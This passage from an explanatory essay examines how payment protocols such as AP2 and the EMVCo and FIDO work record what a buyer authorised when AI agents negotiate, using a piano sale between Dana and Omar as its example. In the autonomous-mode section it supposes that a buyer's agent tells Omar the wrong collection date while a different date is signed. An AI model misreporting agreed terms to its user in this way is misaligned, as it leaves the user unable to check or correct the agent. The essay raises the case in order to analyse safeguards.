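2. The buyer's agent prepares two mandates, one authorising the purchase and one authorising the payment. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
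3. The buyer reads and signs them on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that ordinary code must run without a language model.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates, and signed receipts go back to the buyer's agent.

The signed checkout serves as a numbered proposal, and the mandate records acceptance of that exact version. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can help show what each side saw, which would give a court much more evidence than a message like "Great, that works".

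AP2 covers terms from a free-form conversation only once somebody has written them into the checkout. It doesn't specify how agents bargain, how the buyer's agent works out what the buyer wants, or what the checkout must contain. If Dana's side issued a checkout for $450 with collection on 13 June, Omar would see both terms and could refuse. If the checkout left out the date, he could approve the price and still arrive on the wrong Saturday. AP2 would not be involved at all if he paid in cash.

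The protocol also has an autonomous mode, where the buyer approves limits in advance and the agent signs the final purchase. Suppose Omar allows any piano up to $450 with collection in June. A checkout for 13 June would pass, and he might never read it. His agent could still tell him collection is on the 6th. AP2 presents proof of the user's intent as a protection against agent error and hallucination, but in this case it would protect the payment without catching the wrong pickup date.

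Newer standards work also concentrates on payments. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards, is developing specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes the framework as a way for companies handling a card payment to see what the consumer authorised. The buyer's authorisation wouldn't show that Dana, the seller, had agreed to that price.

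### What the checks cost

Two agents can complete a read-back in a few seconds, but waiting for two people to approve a text can take hours, during which another buyer may appear or an offer may expire. Asking the people only once, after the agents have settled every term, shortens the delay.

Fixed formats can also get in the way of ordinary bargaining. One example rule in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* bars an agent from moving to an offer that is worse for itself two turns in a row without giving a reason code. The rule should stop confused agents from going in circles, but sellers often lower their price twice in a row, and Dana's agent would need a reason code to go from $500 to $450 and then to $425.

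Some checks reveal more private information than others. A shared record must include the date but not the recital or the borrowed van. An outside reader sees everything the agents wrote to each other, and whoever runs that reader may keep it. Under AP2, agents are supposed to reveal only the limits the other side needs to check. If one of those limits is the most Omar would pay, the seller could still learn it. The price is fixed by then, but she could use the figure the next time he wants to buy something.

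Inattention is the hardest problem to control, because people who face an approval request for every small purchase will probably start tapping yes without reading. In the experiment with added terms, most pairs accepted the language model's proposal. The researchers suggest that participants saw it as a neutral intermediary, but some may have agreed without reading closely. Instead of asking for a yes, a screen could ask Omar to pick the collection date himself and compare his choice, which would have been the 6th, with the record.

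For a cheap item that is easy to return, a precise read-back is probably enough. For the piano, numbered proposals and one short text that both people approve are justified, because an hour's delay would have been a much smaller problem for Dana and Omar than the wrong Saturday was.
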